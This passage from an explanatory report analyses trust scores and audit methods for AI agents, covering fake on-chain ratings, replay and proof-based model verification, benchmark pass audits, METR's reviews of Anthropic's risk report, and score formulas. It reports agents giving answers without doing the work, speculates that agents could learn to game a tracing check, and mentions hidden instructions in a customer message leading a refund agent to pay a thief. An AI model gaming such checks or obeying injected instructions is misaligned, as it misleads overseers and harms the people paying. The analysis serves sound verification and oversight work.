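Coordinated ratings don't always raise an agent's score. Among agents that still had ratings after the flagged ones were removed, the flagged ratings had raised the median agent's score by 11.0 points on Ethereum but lowered it by 9.1 on BSC and 0.2 on Base. Some of the flagged wallets may belong to automated testing services rather than cheats.

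A small project's page, *ERC-8004 on Celo Mainnet*, describes a clearer case on another blockchain. One agent's displayed average rating fell from 98 to 35 after the project removed 936 wallets. The project ignores any wallet with fewer than five transactions, which would also exclude a genuine customer with a new wallet.

### Replies to the findings

Defenders of ERC-8004 can reply that callers are supposed to choose whose ratings to count, or that other companies already calculate better scores from the same data, as Quicknode does in its *Reputation formula (v1.3)*. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) instead replaces the global score with limits on payments. The table shows how far each of these three approaches meets the four conditions.

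| | Common scale | Robustness | Real interactions | Cost of manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing reviewers and tags | Partly | Yes, if the reviewers are honest | Only if the reviewers check | Yes, if the reviewers are hard to bribe |
| Quicknode's formula | Mostly | Partly | No | Hardly |
| AgentValve | Uses money instead of ratings | Yes | Yes, through payments | Limits the gain |

#### Choosing whose ratings to count

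The specification never presents the raw mean as a score. According to CryptoSlate, it leaves marketplaces, insurers and auditors to build their own scores, and it warns that fake reviewers can distort summaries unless callers filter whose ratings count. The payment company could count only ratings from ten banks it knows, so that 10,000 fake wallets would have no effect.

This is a good defence of the standard, but it does little to help the payment company judge a stranger's agent that none of those banks has rated. Xiong and colleagues add that the services expected to rate the reviewers do not exist yet. Others may also use the unadjusted average. HOL's *HCS-25 (Signal)*, part of a proposed common trust score, collects each agent's average ERC-8004 rating and number of ratings.

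Some projects have tried to standardize the scale, but their schemes work only for those who adopt them. SATI's *Agent Reputation Guide* suggests units for common tags and converts ratings of one to five stars into scores of 20 to 100. Clicks Protocol's *Clicks Attestor Schema V1* (2026) sets its own scale for the reviewers it accepts.

#### Quicknode's formula

Quicknode runs a website for browsing ERC-8004 agents. Where there is no Validation Registry, its score is

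0.588 × *F* + 0.235 × *U* + 0.176 × *R*

*F* is the mean rating, *U* is the number of different reviewers as a percentage of the number of ratings, and *R* is the percentage of ratings that reviewers have not withdrawn. Quicknode calculates *F* using only ratings between 0 and 100 that have one of 16 approved tags, so the rating of −155,045 would not affect it.

One approved tag is response time, recorded in milliseconds according to SATI's guide. An agent that answers in 90 milliseconds would get 90 out of 100 on this tag, while a faster one that answers in 20 would get 20.

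*U* is meant to detect fake reviewers, but a new wallet for every rating makes it perfect, while loyal customers lower it. Here are two invented agents on Base:

| | Honest agent | Agent with fake reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 40, from 20 customers | 10, from 10 new wallets |
| *F* | 80 | 100 |
| *U* | 50 | 100 |
| *R* | 100 | 100 |
| Score | 76 | 100 |

Both would have "medium" confidence, which requires five to 49 ratings. The ten fake ones would cost about three cents in fees.

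Quicknode has two further filters. It ignores an agent's ratings for a tag if they make up more than 30% of all ratings with that tag, and it divides *F* by four if at least 20 ratings are nearly identical. If the attacker used 1,500 wallets that all gave 100, the second filter would cut *F* to 25, but the score would still be 56 because *U* and *R* would remain perfect. If the first filter removed all the ratings, the score would still be 41. In both cases, two good signals would again compensate for strong evidence of fraud.

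Quicknode's *ERC-8004 Reputation Registry* (2026) says that the site also penalises reviewers whose wallets have little history. The published formula contains no such penalty.

If the flagging is roughly right, coordinated reviewers wrote more than nine in ten ratings on Base and about four in ten on Ethereum. Scores on the two chains are therefore based on very different ratings, although Quicknode says that a score of 78 means the same on both because the formula is the same.

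#### Limiting payments with AgentValve

Zhang and colleagues start from a network in which each participant states how much money it is willing to risk on another. A payment goes ahead only if a chain of these limits connects the payer to the recipient and each limit has enough left to cover the payment. The amount of the payment is then reserved on every link in the chain. Good or neutral feedback from the payer releases the reserved amount, while bad feedback uses it up permanently.

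Suppose two honest companies each set a $10 limit for a refund agent that belongs to a thief. The thief then creates 10,000 more agents and sets limits of $1,000 between them. Any payment from the companies to these agents must still pass through one of the two $10 links, so the companies can lose at most $20 in total, regardless of any fake ratings.

The thief could instead pose as a customer, pay honest agents and leave bad feedback to use up their limits. AgentValve caps the length of a chain, which keeps this damage within a fixed multiple of what the thief has paid honest agents.

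Zhang and colleagues tested a prototype on a network built from Ethereum transactions between January and August 2026, with simulated attacks using up to 10,000 fake identities. Losses stayed within the limit, as the design guarantees. The guarantee depends on someone choosing a starting group of participants whom everyone assumes to be honest.

Approving a common payment costs about $0.04 to $0.21. That is trivial for a $240 refund but too much for an agent that charges a few cents per request. AgentValve also only limits what a company can lose to a dishonest agent, and doesn't show whether an honest agent handles refunds well.

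### How much of this applies to scores that companies run

Company-run scores are much less exposed to fake reviewers. The retailer's score comes from its own logs and monitor, so a stranger can't pay a third of a cent to add a record. If the retailer also used customers' ratings, it could limit them to buyers, so each fake rating would cost at least the price of the cheapest item.

Runtime trust scores also lack a common scale, as the comparison of the retailer's and the shop's scores showed, and they have the same problem with small samples.

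Companies that score their own agents also have a conflict of interest. ERC-8004 tries to prevent this by stopping owners from rating their own agents, although an owner can get around the rule with a new wallet. When the retailer scores its own refund agent, it is the only rater, and it gains if the payment company raises the agent's limit. Xiong and colleagues could trace suspicious ratings to their source because every record was public, but the payment company can check the retailer's logs only if the retailer shares them.

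## Auditing a score and verifying it from outside

The shop sends the payment company its refund agent's score, 0.998, and the records behind it. The records cover 500 refunds, one of which the shop's monitor flagged. Before raising the agent's limit, the payment company needs to answer four questions, and a yes to one doesn't imply a yes to the next.

| Question | Main way to check | How the next answer could still be no |
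|---|---|---|
| Did the shop issue this score? | A digital signature | The shop signed 0.998, but its monitor flagged ten refunds, so its formula gives 0.98 |
| Did the shop follow its stated formula? | Recalculate the score from the records | The records give 0.998, but the shop left out 12 refunds, all of them flagged |
| Are the records true and complete? | Compare them with other people's records, or run the model again | All 512 refunds are there, but the vendor replaced the model yesterday |
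| Does the score predict behaviour? | Compare earlier scores with what happened later | |

With the 12 missing refunds included, the score would be 1 − 13/512, or about 0.975. Cryptography can show who issued a score and reveal later changes to the records, but it can't show that the score predicts anything.

### What a signature proves

A digital signature uses two linked keys, one that the shop keeps secret and one that it publishes. The shop uses the secret key and the exact text of its message to produce the signature, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the message. If somebody changes 0.98 to 0.998 in transit, the check fails.

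The signed message needs to name the agent and include a date as well as the score. If it doesn't name the agent, the shop could attach a good agent's score to a bad one. If it has no date, last month's score still passes the check today, a problem that Hood's AGTP draft addresses with signed timestamps.

Metere (2026), in *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts*, describes the limits of signatures on skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that an agent loads for a particular kind of work. A signature shows that somebody endorsed the skill at some point, but not that the skill behaves as described. Metere therefore gives each skill one of four levels:

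- "Unverified" is the default. A person must approve every irreversible action that the agent takes while using the skill.
- "Declared" means that an authorised signer has examined the skill and vouches for a list of what it can do. Actions on the list no longer need a person.
- "Tested" means that the skill has also passed a set of adversarial tests.
- "Formal" means that software has proved that the skill stays within its list. Metere calls this level aspirational.

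Metere prefers fixed levels to a continuous trust score because an agent might gradually argue its way up a continuous scale, whereas a level is a single decision that somebody can audit and revoke. This is a good argument against scores that depend on what the agent writes, such as a judging model's verdict. It is weaker against a score based on disputed refunds, because an agent can't talk a bank out of a dispute the bank has already filed. A "declared" level also depends on how carefully the signer checked, so the payment company would need to know something about the signer.

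### Recalculating the score

To recalculate a score, an outsider needs the inputs, the formula and a way to know that neither has changed since the score was calculated. Recalculation catches simple mistakes, such as the one in the KYA example, where the published points add up to 85 instead of 77. If a judging model supplied one of the signals, the outsider can use its recorded verdict as an input and recalculate the rest.

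Kroehl (2026), in *Trust Without Trusting*, builds a whole protocol on this idea. Kroehl's company, MolTrust, runs a registry of AI agents. The protocol publishes a dataset and records a fingerprint of it on several blockchains. Anyone can then download the data, check that it matches the fingerprint and apply a published rule, so nobody has to trust an official measurer. The rule concerns the companies that rely on the registry, and its answer is yes only if five conditions all hold:

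1. At least 31 days have passed since the company fixed the thresholds, and no qualified participant has vetoed them.
2. At least 101 participants qualify.
3. They fall into at least four independent clusters, judged by who endorses whom.
4. No participant has more than 10% of the total weight.
5. No cluster has more than 33%.

The five conditions measure how widely and evenly participants have adopted the system. None of them tests an admission decision, although Kroehl presents the result as a check on whether a marketplace or consortium applied its own admission rules. A marketplace could meet all five and still reject a refund agent that its rules allow. Another part of the protocol is closer to what the payment company needs. It compares a proposed action with the agent's signed authorisation, which may include a spending limit and permitted hours, and outsiders can recalculate the verdict.

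The rule also takes some of its inputs from MolTrust. A participant qualifies only if it passes a filter for fake identities and has a high enough trust score, which the registry computes. An outsider who recalculates the rule can confirm that the registry counted the qualified participants correctly, but not that their scores reflect what they did.

Much of this is still a plan. In June 2026 the registry had only dozens of agents, and the network-wide rule was not yet in force. During the first stage, only people with a data-protection contract will be able to see the underlying data and recalculate the score.

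### Finding records that are missing

Recalculating the score can't reveal that the shop left 12 refunds out of its log. Metere has a test for this, originally meant for checking skills. It requires an agent's effects on the world to match, one to one, the actions that the log lists as approved and carried out. The payment company is well placed to apply this test because it sent the money. If its books show 512 refunds and the shop's log shows 500, the log is incomplete.

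The comparison works only for actions that somebody else also records. The payment company has no record of a customer complaint that the agent deleted. The comparison also would not reveal that the shop had changed a refund's label from "flagged" to "not flagged".

### Running the model again

The records could also be false about which model made the decisions. The shop might have had the expensive model approved and then switched to a cheaper one. Zhou (2026), in *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, proposes to detect this by replay:

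1. The log stores fingerprints of the agent's input and output, along with the model version, the tools and the random seed. Whoever sent the input also signs its fingerprint, so the agent can't later claim to have received something else.
2. A verifier obtains the original input and runs the declared model on it again with the same settings.
3. The verifier compares the new output with the recorded one. If they differ too much, the record fails.

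Zhou's main measure of similarity, CharMatch, compares the outputs position by position:

CharMatch = number of positions with the same character / length of the longer output

This is a poor guide to meaning. "Refund $240 approved" and "Refund of $240 approved" mean the same thing but score only 7/23, or 0.30, because the extra word shifts every character after the first seven. "Refund $240 approved" and "Refund $940 approved" give different amounts but score 0.95, because only one of their 20 characters differs. In a 100-character payment instruction, the same change would score 0.99.

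For agents that write code, Zhou sets the passing score at 0.98, which the 100-character instruction would meet despite its wrong amount. For agents that write prose, the passing score is 0.10, because honest reruns often differ in wording. Outputs from different providers' models average 0.114, which is above this threshold, although Zhou describes them as "well below" it. A substitute model's output with average similarity would therefore pass. The average covers all six kinds of task in the experiment, so the figure for prose alone may be lower, but Zhou gives no evidence that 0.10 separates an honest rerun from a different model's output.

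Later in the paper, Zhou fits a threshold of 0.146 to the data. Even at that threshold, the pass rate for honest reruns is only 57 percentage points higher than for substitutes. If 10% of substitutes passed, for example, 33% of honest reruns would fail. To address this, Zhou adds three more measures of similarity and flags an output that fails any of them, which catches more substitutes but can also reject more honest reruns.

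How well replay works depends heavily on the model. With randomness set to zero, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.987 against its own earlier outputs, while Kimi K2.5 scored 0.169. Replay did much better in a test with three small open models that Zhou had retrained to contain backdoors. It detected at least 90% of them in every configuration, because the retraining had also changed the models' ordinary answers. An attacker who changed those answers less might avoid detection.

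Passing many replays does limit how often a substitute can differ. If *n* randomly chosen records all pass, then with confidence 1 − *α* the share of the agent's outputs that would fail is at most

1 − *α*^(1/*n*)

If all 50 records pass, we can say with 99% confidence that at most about 9% of outputs fall below the threshold. If all 500 pass, the limit is about 0.9%. But if the threshold is so low that a different model's outputs would usually pass too, 500 passes are weak evidence that the model is the right one.

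A perfect replay can also reproduce a bad decision. If a customer's message contained hidden instructions to pay a thief, the genuine model may follow them again when the verifier reruns it, and the record would then pass. When the shop's agent passes a refund to the payment company's agent, replaying the second agent shows only that it correctly handled what it received. Zhou proves more generally that one unverifiable agent breaks the chain of verification for all the agents after it.

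### Proving which model answered

Replay requires access to the same model version, which a provider may refuse. A cryptographic proof avoids the need for that access. According to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a workshop report published by FAR.AI, auditors want such a proof because it would show whether the model now running is the one outsiders evaluated or a modified version to which the results no longer apply.

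Anthropic released FlashProve, a prototype, in November 2026. The provider publishes a fingerprint of the model's internal values, then attaches a proof to each reply. Anyone with the fingerprint, the question and the reply can check the proof without seeing those values. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), checking a proof for a request of 1,024 tokens (pieces of text) takes 17 to 21 seconds, and running the model with proofs takes about 72 to 94 times as much computing per graphics processor as running it without.

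That cost might be acceptable for a $240 refund if the model's reply costs a cent or two. The length limit is a bigger obstacle. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports that FlashProve handles at most 1,024 tokens of context, and the shop's refund policy alone could fill that. The version of the model that the proof covers also uses whole-number arithmetic and no randomness, so its replies may differ from the ordinary model's.

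### How recorded successes hold up

Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026), in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, did for benchmark scores roughly what the payment company would like to do for the shop's. They took tasks that a benchmark had marked as passed and applied four checks:

- Regrading: does the benchmark's own grading program confirm the pass when it runs again on the saved output?
- Tracing: did the agent work out its answer, or did it copy the answer or make it up?
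- Reporting: did the agent make a seriously false claim about its work?
- Repetition: does the result stay in the same band (pass, partial or fail) over five runs?

The main benchmark, Agents' Last Exam, consists of long professional tasks that programs grade against experts' answers. Five agents attempted 108 of its tasks. They used the models Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Muse Spark 1.2, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.6 Flash. All five then repeated the same 50 tasks, which included 84 recorded passes. For a second benchmark, Terminal-Bench, Sediqin and colleagues used public runs of 66 computer tasks by five partly different agents, with 180 recorded passes. A pass could fail more than one check:

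| | Agents' Last Exam, of 84 passes | Terminal-Bench, of 180 passes |
|---|---|---|
| Failed regrading | 34 | 24 |
| Failed tracing | 31 | 19 |
| Failed reporting | 7 | 12 |
| Failed repetition | 20 | 68 |
| Cleared all four | 19 (22.6%) | 76 (42.2%) |

On Agents' Last Exam, the share of recorded passes that cleared all four checks ranged from one of 13 for Gemini 3.6 Flash to eight of 20 for Claude Opus 5. Each agent had too few passes for a reliable ranking, but for every agent, most recorded passes failed at least one check.

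The 77% of passes that failed at least one check were not necessarily false. A pass counted as failing if the grading program couldn't run again, and without those cases the share that cleared every check rises to 25.7%. A tracing failure means that no computation behind the answer could be found, not that the agent meant to cheat. Repetition is also a strict test, since an agent that succeeds in 90% of attempts has only a 59% chance of passing five times in a row.

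The share of tasks that change band when repeated also varies between sets of runs. When Sediqin and colleagues repeated 87 tasks with Claude Sonnet 4.6, 25.3% changed band. In a separate set of runs on 50 of the same tasks with identical settings, 46.0% did.

The evidence that agents sometimes skip the work is stronger. Researchers checked by hand all 63 cases in which tracing had found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.6 Sol gave an answer without working it out, and confirmed every one. They also planted correct answers in runs that tracing had cleared. Tracing detected 36 of the 38 planted answers that simply appeared, but only 2 of the 45 written by a program that the agent ran. The true rate of invented answers could therefore be higher than the rate found by tracing.

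Sediqin and colleagues report that regrading and repetition alone account for 77% of the rejections on Agents' Last Exam and 87% on Terminal-Bench, and they describe these as free of model judgement. This description is slightly overstated, because a language model labels how serious each grading rule is before regrading starts.

All of these checks re-examine recorded benchmark scores. A live refund agent would be harder to check, because the shop has no expert's answer for each refund and can't issue the same refund five times to see whether the agent is consistent. It could save the inputs of old refunds and rerun them with the payment tool disconnected, which would at least measure consistency.

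### What unpublished evidence can change

Some evidence is too sensitive to publish, so an outsider may have to rely on somebody who has seen it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that its models are unlikely to cause catastrophic harm by pursuing the wrong goals. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed this argument in October. Its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based on the internal version of the report, which contains material missing from the public one.

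Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low as of July 2026. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, not on Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

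So a reader of the public version could have reached the same overall verdict while overestimating the monitoring. This matters for later models, whose abilities will grow while the monitoring may not improve. The review concerns a company's report on its models, not a runtime score, but a shop that shares only its best examples could mislead the payment company in the same way.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe the review as fairly lightweight and based only on the internal report. Anthropic could have redacted parts of the review or vetoed its publication, but it did neither.

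METR later got much wider access, and its judgement again differed from Anthropic's. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risk was low but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. However, in the companion *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Confidential access can give one outsider a better answer, but everyone else has to trust that outsider.

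### What an audit record must contain

Which questions an auditor can answer depends on what the shop wrote down at the time. Zhou and Metere each list fields for a log of an agent's actions. A trust score also needs its signals, its formula and the later outcome. For the grinder refund, a full record would contain the following:

| What to record | In the grinder case | What an outsider can then check |
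|---|---|---|
| Agent, model version, tools and permissions | The refund agent, with a $250 limit | Whether the score describes this deployment |
| Time and serial number | 2:15 pm, refund 312 | Whether the score was recent, and whether a record is missing |
| Input, output and model settings | The customer's message, the photograph and the proposed payment | Whether the declared model gives a similar answer |
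| Each signal and where it came from | The account is one day old, according to the bank | Whether the inputs are true |
| Formula version, weights, gates and result | A weighted sum of 0.768 | Whether the shop followed its formula |
| The decision and who or what made it | A rule approved the payment | Who is responsible |
| What happened next | The payment company sent $240 | Whether the log matches the payment |
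| Later outcome | The bank disputed the refund after three weeks | Whether the score predicted anything |

Two additions make the log hard to alter. Each record includes a fingerprint of the previous one, so deleting or changing a record breaks the chain, and both parties to an exchange sign its record. In Zhou's tests with real models, this and the other checks added about 10 milliseconds to a process that took a minute. Each record needs about 250 bytes, so the large retailer's 50,000 actions a day would take up 12.5 megabytes, plus storage for the original messages.

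The chain can't show that a record was never written. Zhou's basic design assumes that whoever runs the log doesn't leave records out. The payment company needs to check that assumption, so it would still have to compare the log with its own books.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 12 of the EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, requires AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people notice when a system becomes risky or changes substantially, and support later monitoring. Article 19 requires providers, who develop the system or market it under their own name, to keep the logs they control for at least six months. Article 26 requires the same of companies that use the system.

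Article 72 requires providers to monitor a system after it goes on the market. They must follow a written plan, collect and analyse data on its performance throughout its lifetime, and check that it still meets the Act's requirements. Where relevant, the monitoring includes how the system interacts with other AI systems.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but that year the EU agreed to postpone them. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety rules, such as lifts.

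The shop's refund agent is probably not high-risk. Annex III covers systems that assess whether people are creditworthy, but it exempts systems that detect financial fraud and doesn't mention refunds. The agent that reviews loan applicants in KYA's bank example would probably count as high-risk.

Even then, the payment company couldn't get answers to its questions through the Act. The Act doesn't require a trust score, and it gives access to a provider's logs to public authorities, not business partners, so the payment company would have to ask for access in its contract. Six months is also a short time for judging rare failures. A shop that sends 60 refunds a day sends about 11,000 in that time, so a failure that happens once in 4,000 refunds would appear only two or three times.

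### Privacy and trade secrets

A complete record of the grinder refund contains the customer's name, bank account and photograph. Publishing it would expose the customer, and a permanent public record is hard to reconcile with the EU right to have personal data erased. Publishing a fingerprint instead hides the content of a long message, but anyone can recover something as short as an eight-digit account number by computing the fingerprints of all 100 million possibilities and finding the match.

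Kroehl's protocol adds a secret key to each fingerprint, so guessing no longer works. To erase a customer's data, the registry destroys the key. The fingerprint stays in the public record, but nobody can connect it to a person any more. But nobody can recheck that record's contents either, so a shop that had erased many records could only ask the payment company to accept its old score without checking it.

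Companies also want to keep their formulas and tools private. If the shop publishes that it queries refunds above $200 to new accounts, thieves will keep their requests below that amount. Zhou describes signatures that let an agent prove one fact, such as having a high enough trust tier, without revealing the rest of its certificate. Checking such a signature takes about 14 milliseconds instead of 0.1. The signature hides the shop's list of tools, but whoever checks the proof must still trust whoever assigned the tier.

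In a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in METR's assessment on similar grounds. McCandlish accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details are commercially sensitive and could help other companies speed up too. That argument is reasonable for research methods but harder to make for a refund agent's error counts, since a competitor would learn little from them about how to build one.

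### Issuers paid by those they score

An independent issuer has less reason than the shop to inflate the score of the shop's agent, unless the shop pays the issuer. An issuer that gives low scores may lose customers to one that gives higher scores.

Even honest issuers can produce this effect if the shop chooses which score to publish. Say the agent deserves 0.75, and five issuers each estimate this with a typical error of 0.05. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the highest of the five scores will on average be

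0.75 + 1.16 × 0.05 ≈ 0.81

A shop that shows only its best score would then usually clear a threshold of 0.80 without anyone lying. The payment company can prevent this by choosing the issuer itself, or by requiring every issuer to publish all the scores it gives.

Refusing payment removes only part of an evaluator's conflict of interest. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR is funded by donations and doesn't accept compensation for its work. But the companies it evaluates give it access to their models and free use of them, which it needs for its research. A company could withdraw that access after a harsh review. METR's public disagreements with Anthropic suggest that this risk hasn't stopped it from criticising, although outsiders can't see any criticism it withheld.

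An issuer can also bias a score by choosing the formula after seeing the data. If the shop's agent does badly on disputes but well on speed, the issuer can raise its score by shifting a little weight from disputes to speed. Kroehl's protocol guards against this by fixing thresholds publicly before data collection, then allowing 31 days for objections. The same rule would work for a trust score, as long as the issuer starts a new series whenever it changes the formula.

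### Scores that become targets

Once a score determines how much an agent may spend, the shop and its vendor have a reason to raise the score without improving the agent. They could do this without faking any records. For example, if disputes count against the agent, the shop could make disputes harder to file. If a monitor checks for certain words, the vendor could train the agent to avoid them.

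Sediqin and colleagues' tracing check would be vulnerable to this. It caught nearly all planted answers that just appeared, but almost none that a program had written out. Agents now have no particular reason to prefer one over the other. If developers trained agents to pass the check, the agents could learn to invent an answer and have a program print it. The share of passes that looked genuine would then rise without any change in the work.

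An issuer can make this harder by keeping some of its tests secret and replacing them often, but then outsiders can't recalculate the score from published inputs. As a compromise, the issuer can publish a fingerprint of the secret tests before using them, and the tests themselves once they are retired. The payment company could then recalculate last quarter's score in full and would have to trust the issuer only for the current one.

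## Proposals for a common trust score

The payment company would have less to check if every refund agent came with a trust score calculated in a standard way. Several proposals exist, but they would standardise different things. Hood's AGTP trust draft covers the format in which issuers publish their scores. HOL's *HCS-25 AI Trust Score* and Stone's *SwarmScore V1* (2026) each give a formula. Stone's second draft, *SwarmScore V2 Canary* (2026), adds common safety tests. Sharif's *ATTP* (2026) defines trust levels, each with a payment limit. Tomašev et al. and Al-Refai et al. would instead standardise the evidence behind a score.

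| What becomes standard | Proposal | Comparability conditions it meets | Verification questions it answers | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format | AGTP | Scale and direction | Who issued the score | Issuers may measure different things |
| Formula | HCS-25 | Scale, and weights if both issuers use the same settings | Whether the issuer followed its formula | Agents are scored on different signals |
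| Formula | SwarmScore V1 | Scale, property, weights and period | Who issued the score, and whether it followed the formula | Easy and hard tasks count the same |
| Tests | SwarmScore V2 | Property and tasks, for the safety part | Who issued the score | Outsiders can't repeat the grading |
| Levels | ATTP | Scale, and what each level permits | Who issued the score | Issuers can change the weights and must hide the parts |
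| Evidence | Signed credentials | Property and task | Who vouched for the work | Failures may leave no credential |
| Evidence | Assurance levels | Severity of harm | Depends on the auditor | No common unit of evidence yet |

None of them answers the payment company's last question, whether the score predicts behaviour.

### A common format, modelled on credit scores

Hood requires a score between 0 and 1, the time of calculation and the issuer's signature. A score of 0 means that the agent has proved untrustworthy, 0.5 means that there is too little evidence, and 1 means complete positive evidence. The meaning of any other score, such as 0.78, depends on the policy of whoever uses it.

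The issuer can also publish the five parts of a score listed in the draft: how well the agent's identity is established, evidence about the software it runs, its past behaviour, its reputation with others, and its compliance with policy. In Hood's example, an agent scores 0.95 for identity, 0.80 for software, 0.70 for behaviour and 0.85 for compliance, with no value for reputation. These four values average 0.825, but the overall score is 0.78, so the issuer must have used unequal weights or some other rule, which the record doesn't include. Without that rule, the payment company could confirm who signed the 0.78 but couldn't recalculate it.

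Hood recommends, but does not require, that issuers publish their methods. Some of Hood's other advice would prevent problems described earlier. For example, Hood advises issuers to let a low value for identity or software evidence pull the total down even if the other parts are high, much like a gate. Hood also advises them to give little weight to compliance with their own policies, because that only shows whether the issuer trusts the agent.

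The model for this is credit scoring. In the United States, bureaus such as Experian, Equifax and TransUnion collect evidence about borrowers from many lenders, turn it into scores with formulas that they or other companies keep private, and sell the scores. Two bureaus may score the same person differently, and each lender chooses which bureau to use. Hood accepts the same outcome for agents and invites the credit bureaus to start scoring them.

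The analogy holds up well on one point. Lenders can work with several private formulas because they can compare each score with their own losses, and the payment company could do the same. Suppose banks dispute 3 in 1,000 refunds from agents that one issuer scores at about 0.8, and 12 in 1,000 from agents that another issuer scores at about 0.8. The company can then set a stricter threshold for the second issuer. A common format makes this easier because the same software can read both scores.

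But a credit score predicts a specific event, failure to repay, and the lender always finds out when that happens. Some harmful refunds are never discovered, and many agents do work that has no clear outcome of this kind. Hood doesn't tie the score to any event, so two issuers could both be right about an agent while predicting different things.

A credit score describes one person, but a vendor can replace the model inside an agent overnight. The behaviour part of a trust score gives credit for time in service, so the new model inherits the old one's record unless the issuer discounts it. A company that wants to escape a bad record could also register a new agent under a new domain name for a few dollars, whereas a borrower can't easily get a new Social Security number.

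Unlike borrowers, agents can be copied, which matters most to whoever covers the losses. If 1,000 borrowers each have an independent 2% chance of default, a lender can expect about 20 defaults, and usually between 10 and 30. Suppose instead that 1,000 shops use copies of one refund agent, and its next update has a 2% chance of making it miss a new kind of fraud. The expected number of failures is still 20, but the actual number will be either 0 or 1,000. Copying also has an advantage, because 1,000 shops produce a track record much faster than one.

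### A common formula: HCS-25

HCS-25 comes from Hashgraph Online, or HOL. It collects signals about an agent, a model or a tool from up to 17 sources, converts each to a scale from 0 to 100, and takes a weighted average. If *c*₁, *c*₂ and so on are the converted values and *w*₁, *w*₂ and so on are their weights, the score is

(*w*₁*c*₁ + *w*₂*c*₂ + …) / (*w*₁ + *w*₂ + …)

HOL's sample record has five values:

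| Signal | Value | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Uptime | 99.7 | 1 |
| Ratings on Ethos, a reputation service | 73.1 | 1 |
| Quality of checked outputs | 92.3 | 1 |
| Coverage of checked outputs | 85 | 1 |
| Simple arithmetic questions | 86 | 0.5 |

(99.7 + 73.1 + 92.3 + 85 + 0.5 × 86) / 4.5 ≈ 87.4

This matches the published total only if the check on outputs counts twice, because it is a single source with a weight of 1 and each of its two values gets the full weight. If the two values shared that weight, the total would be 87.0. The difference is small, but anyone recalculating a score has to know which method the issuer used. The sample's raw data also contain only one figure for checked outputs, 0.94, and don't show how it becomes 92.3 and 85.

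Missing signals cause bigger problems. When nobody can test an agent's uptime, HOL calculates the score without that value. The agent in the sample would score 69.6 if it were reachable only 20% of the time, but 83.8 if its operator blocked the uptime tests. The record would note that the uptime value was missing, but a company that looked only at the total would prefer the agent whose operator blocked the tests. HOL's *HCS-25 (Appendix): Adapter Catalog (Informative)* suggests a better rule for the arithmetic questions, which is to count a missing answer as zero for agents that are supposed to chat.

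Two scores can also come from entirely different signals. The source with the largest weight, 6, is how often people prefer a language model's replies in side-by-side comparisons. Take an invented model with 95 on this, 60 on a public leaderboard (weight 1) and 80 for popularity on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models (weight 0.8). Its score is

(6 × 95 + 60 + 0.8 × 80) / 7.8 ≈ 89.0

The model's total is 1.6 points higher than the sample record's 87.4, but the two totals share no signals. Most of the sources measure past performance or popularity. HOL's *HCS-25 (Adapter): Output Verification (Informative)* describes the output check as the exception because it tests an agent's reasoning when the agent makes a decision. ERC-8004 ratings are another of the 17 sources, so cheap fake ratings can affect the total.

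HOL also lets each implementer choose its own sources, weights and rules for when a source applies, so two companies could both follow HCS-25 and give the same agent different scores. Each record includes the version of the settings used, so a careful reader could notice that they differ, but the payment company can't simply sort agents by their HCS-25 totals.

### A common formula: SwarmScore

SwarmScore has only two ingredients, which makes it much easier to compare. Over the last 90 days, let *n*₁ be the number of browser tasks an agent completed and *k*₁ the number that passed verification. Let *n*₂ be the number of paid jobs and *k*₂ the number that settled successfully. The score, out of 1,000, is

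⌊400 × (*k*₁/*n*₁) × min(1, *n*₁/100)⌋ + ⌊600 × (*k*₂/*n*₂) × min(1, *n*₂/50)⌋

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. The last factor in each part is there to stop an agent from getting a high score through a few lucky successes.

It has a side effect that Stone doesn't mention. While an agent has done no more than 50 paid jobs, *n*₂ cancels out and the second part is simply 12 points per success. Failures cost nothing:

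| Jobs settled | Jobs failed | Points, out of 600 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 120 |
| 10 | 40 | 120 |
| 40 | 0 | 480 |
| 40 | 10 | 480 |
| 50 | 0 | 600 |
| 50 | 50 | 300 |

An agent that failed four jobs out of five gets the same points as one that never failed. To tell them apart, a buyer would have to read the success rates, which the certificate lists separately. The first part of the score works the same way up to 100 browser tasks.

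The formula also puts agents that don't do browser tasks at a disadvantage. If the shop's refund agent calls its payment tool directly, it has no browser tasks and can score at most 600, which is below the 700 needed for the "standard" tier.

SwarmScore has a direct effect on money. When a buyer hires an agent, the marketplace holds back part of the payment until the agent delivers. With a score of *S*, the share held back is

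max(0.25, 1 − *S*/1,250)

A new agent with a score of 0 has the whole payment held back. At 700 points, 44% is held back, so the agent gets $560 of a $1,000 payment at once. At 1,000 points, it gets $750 at once.

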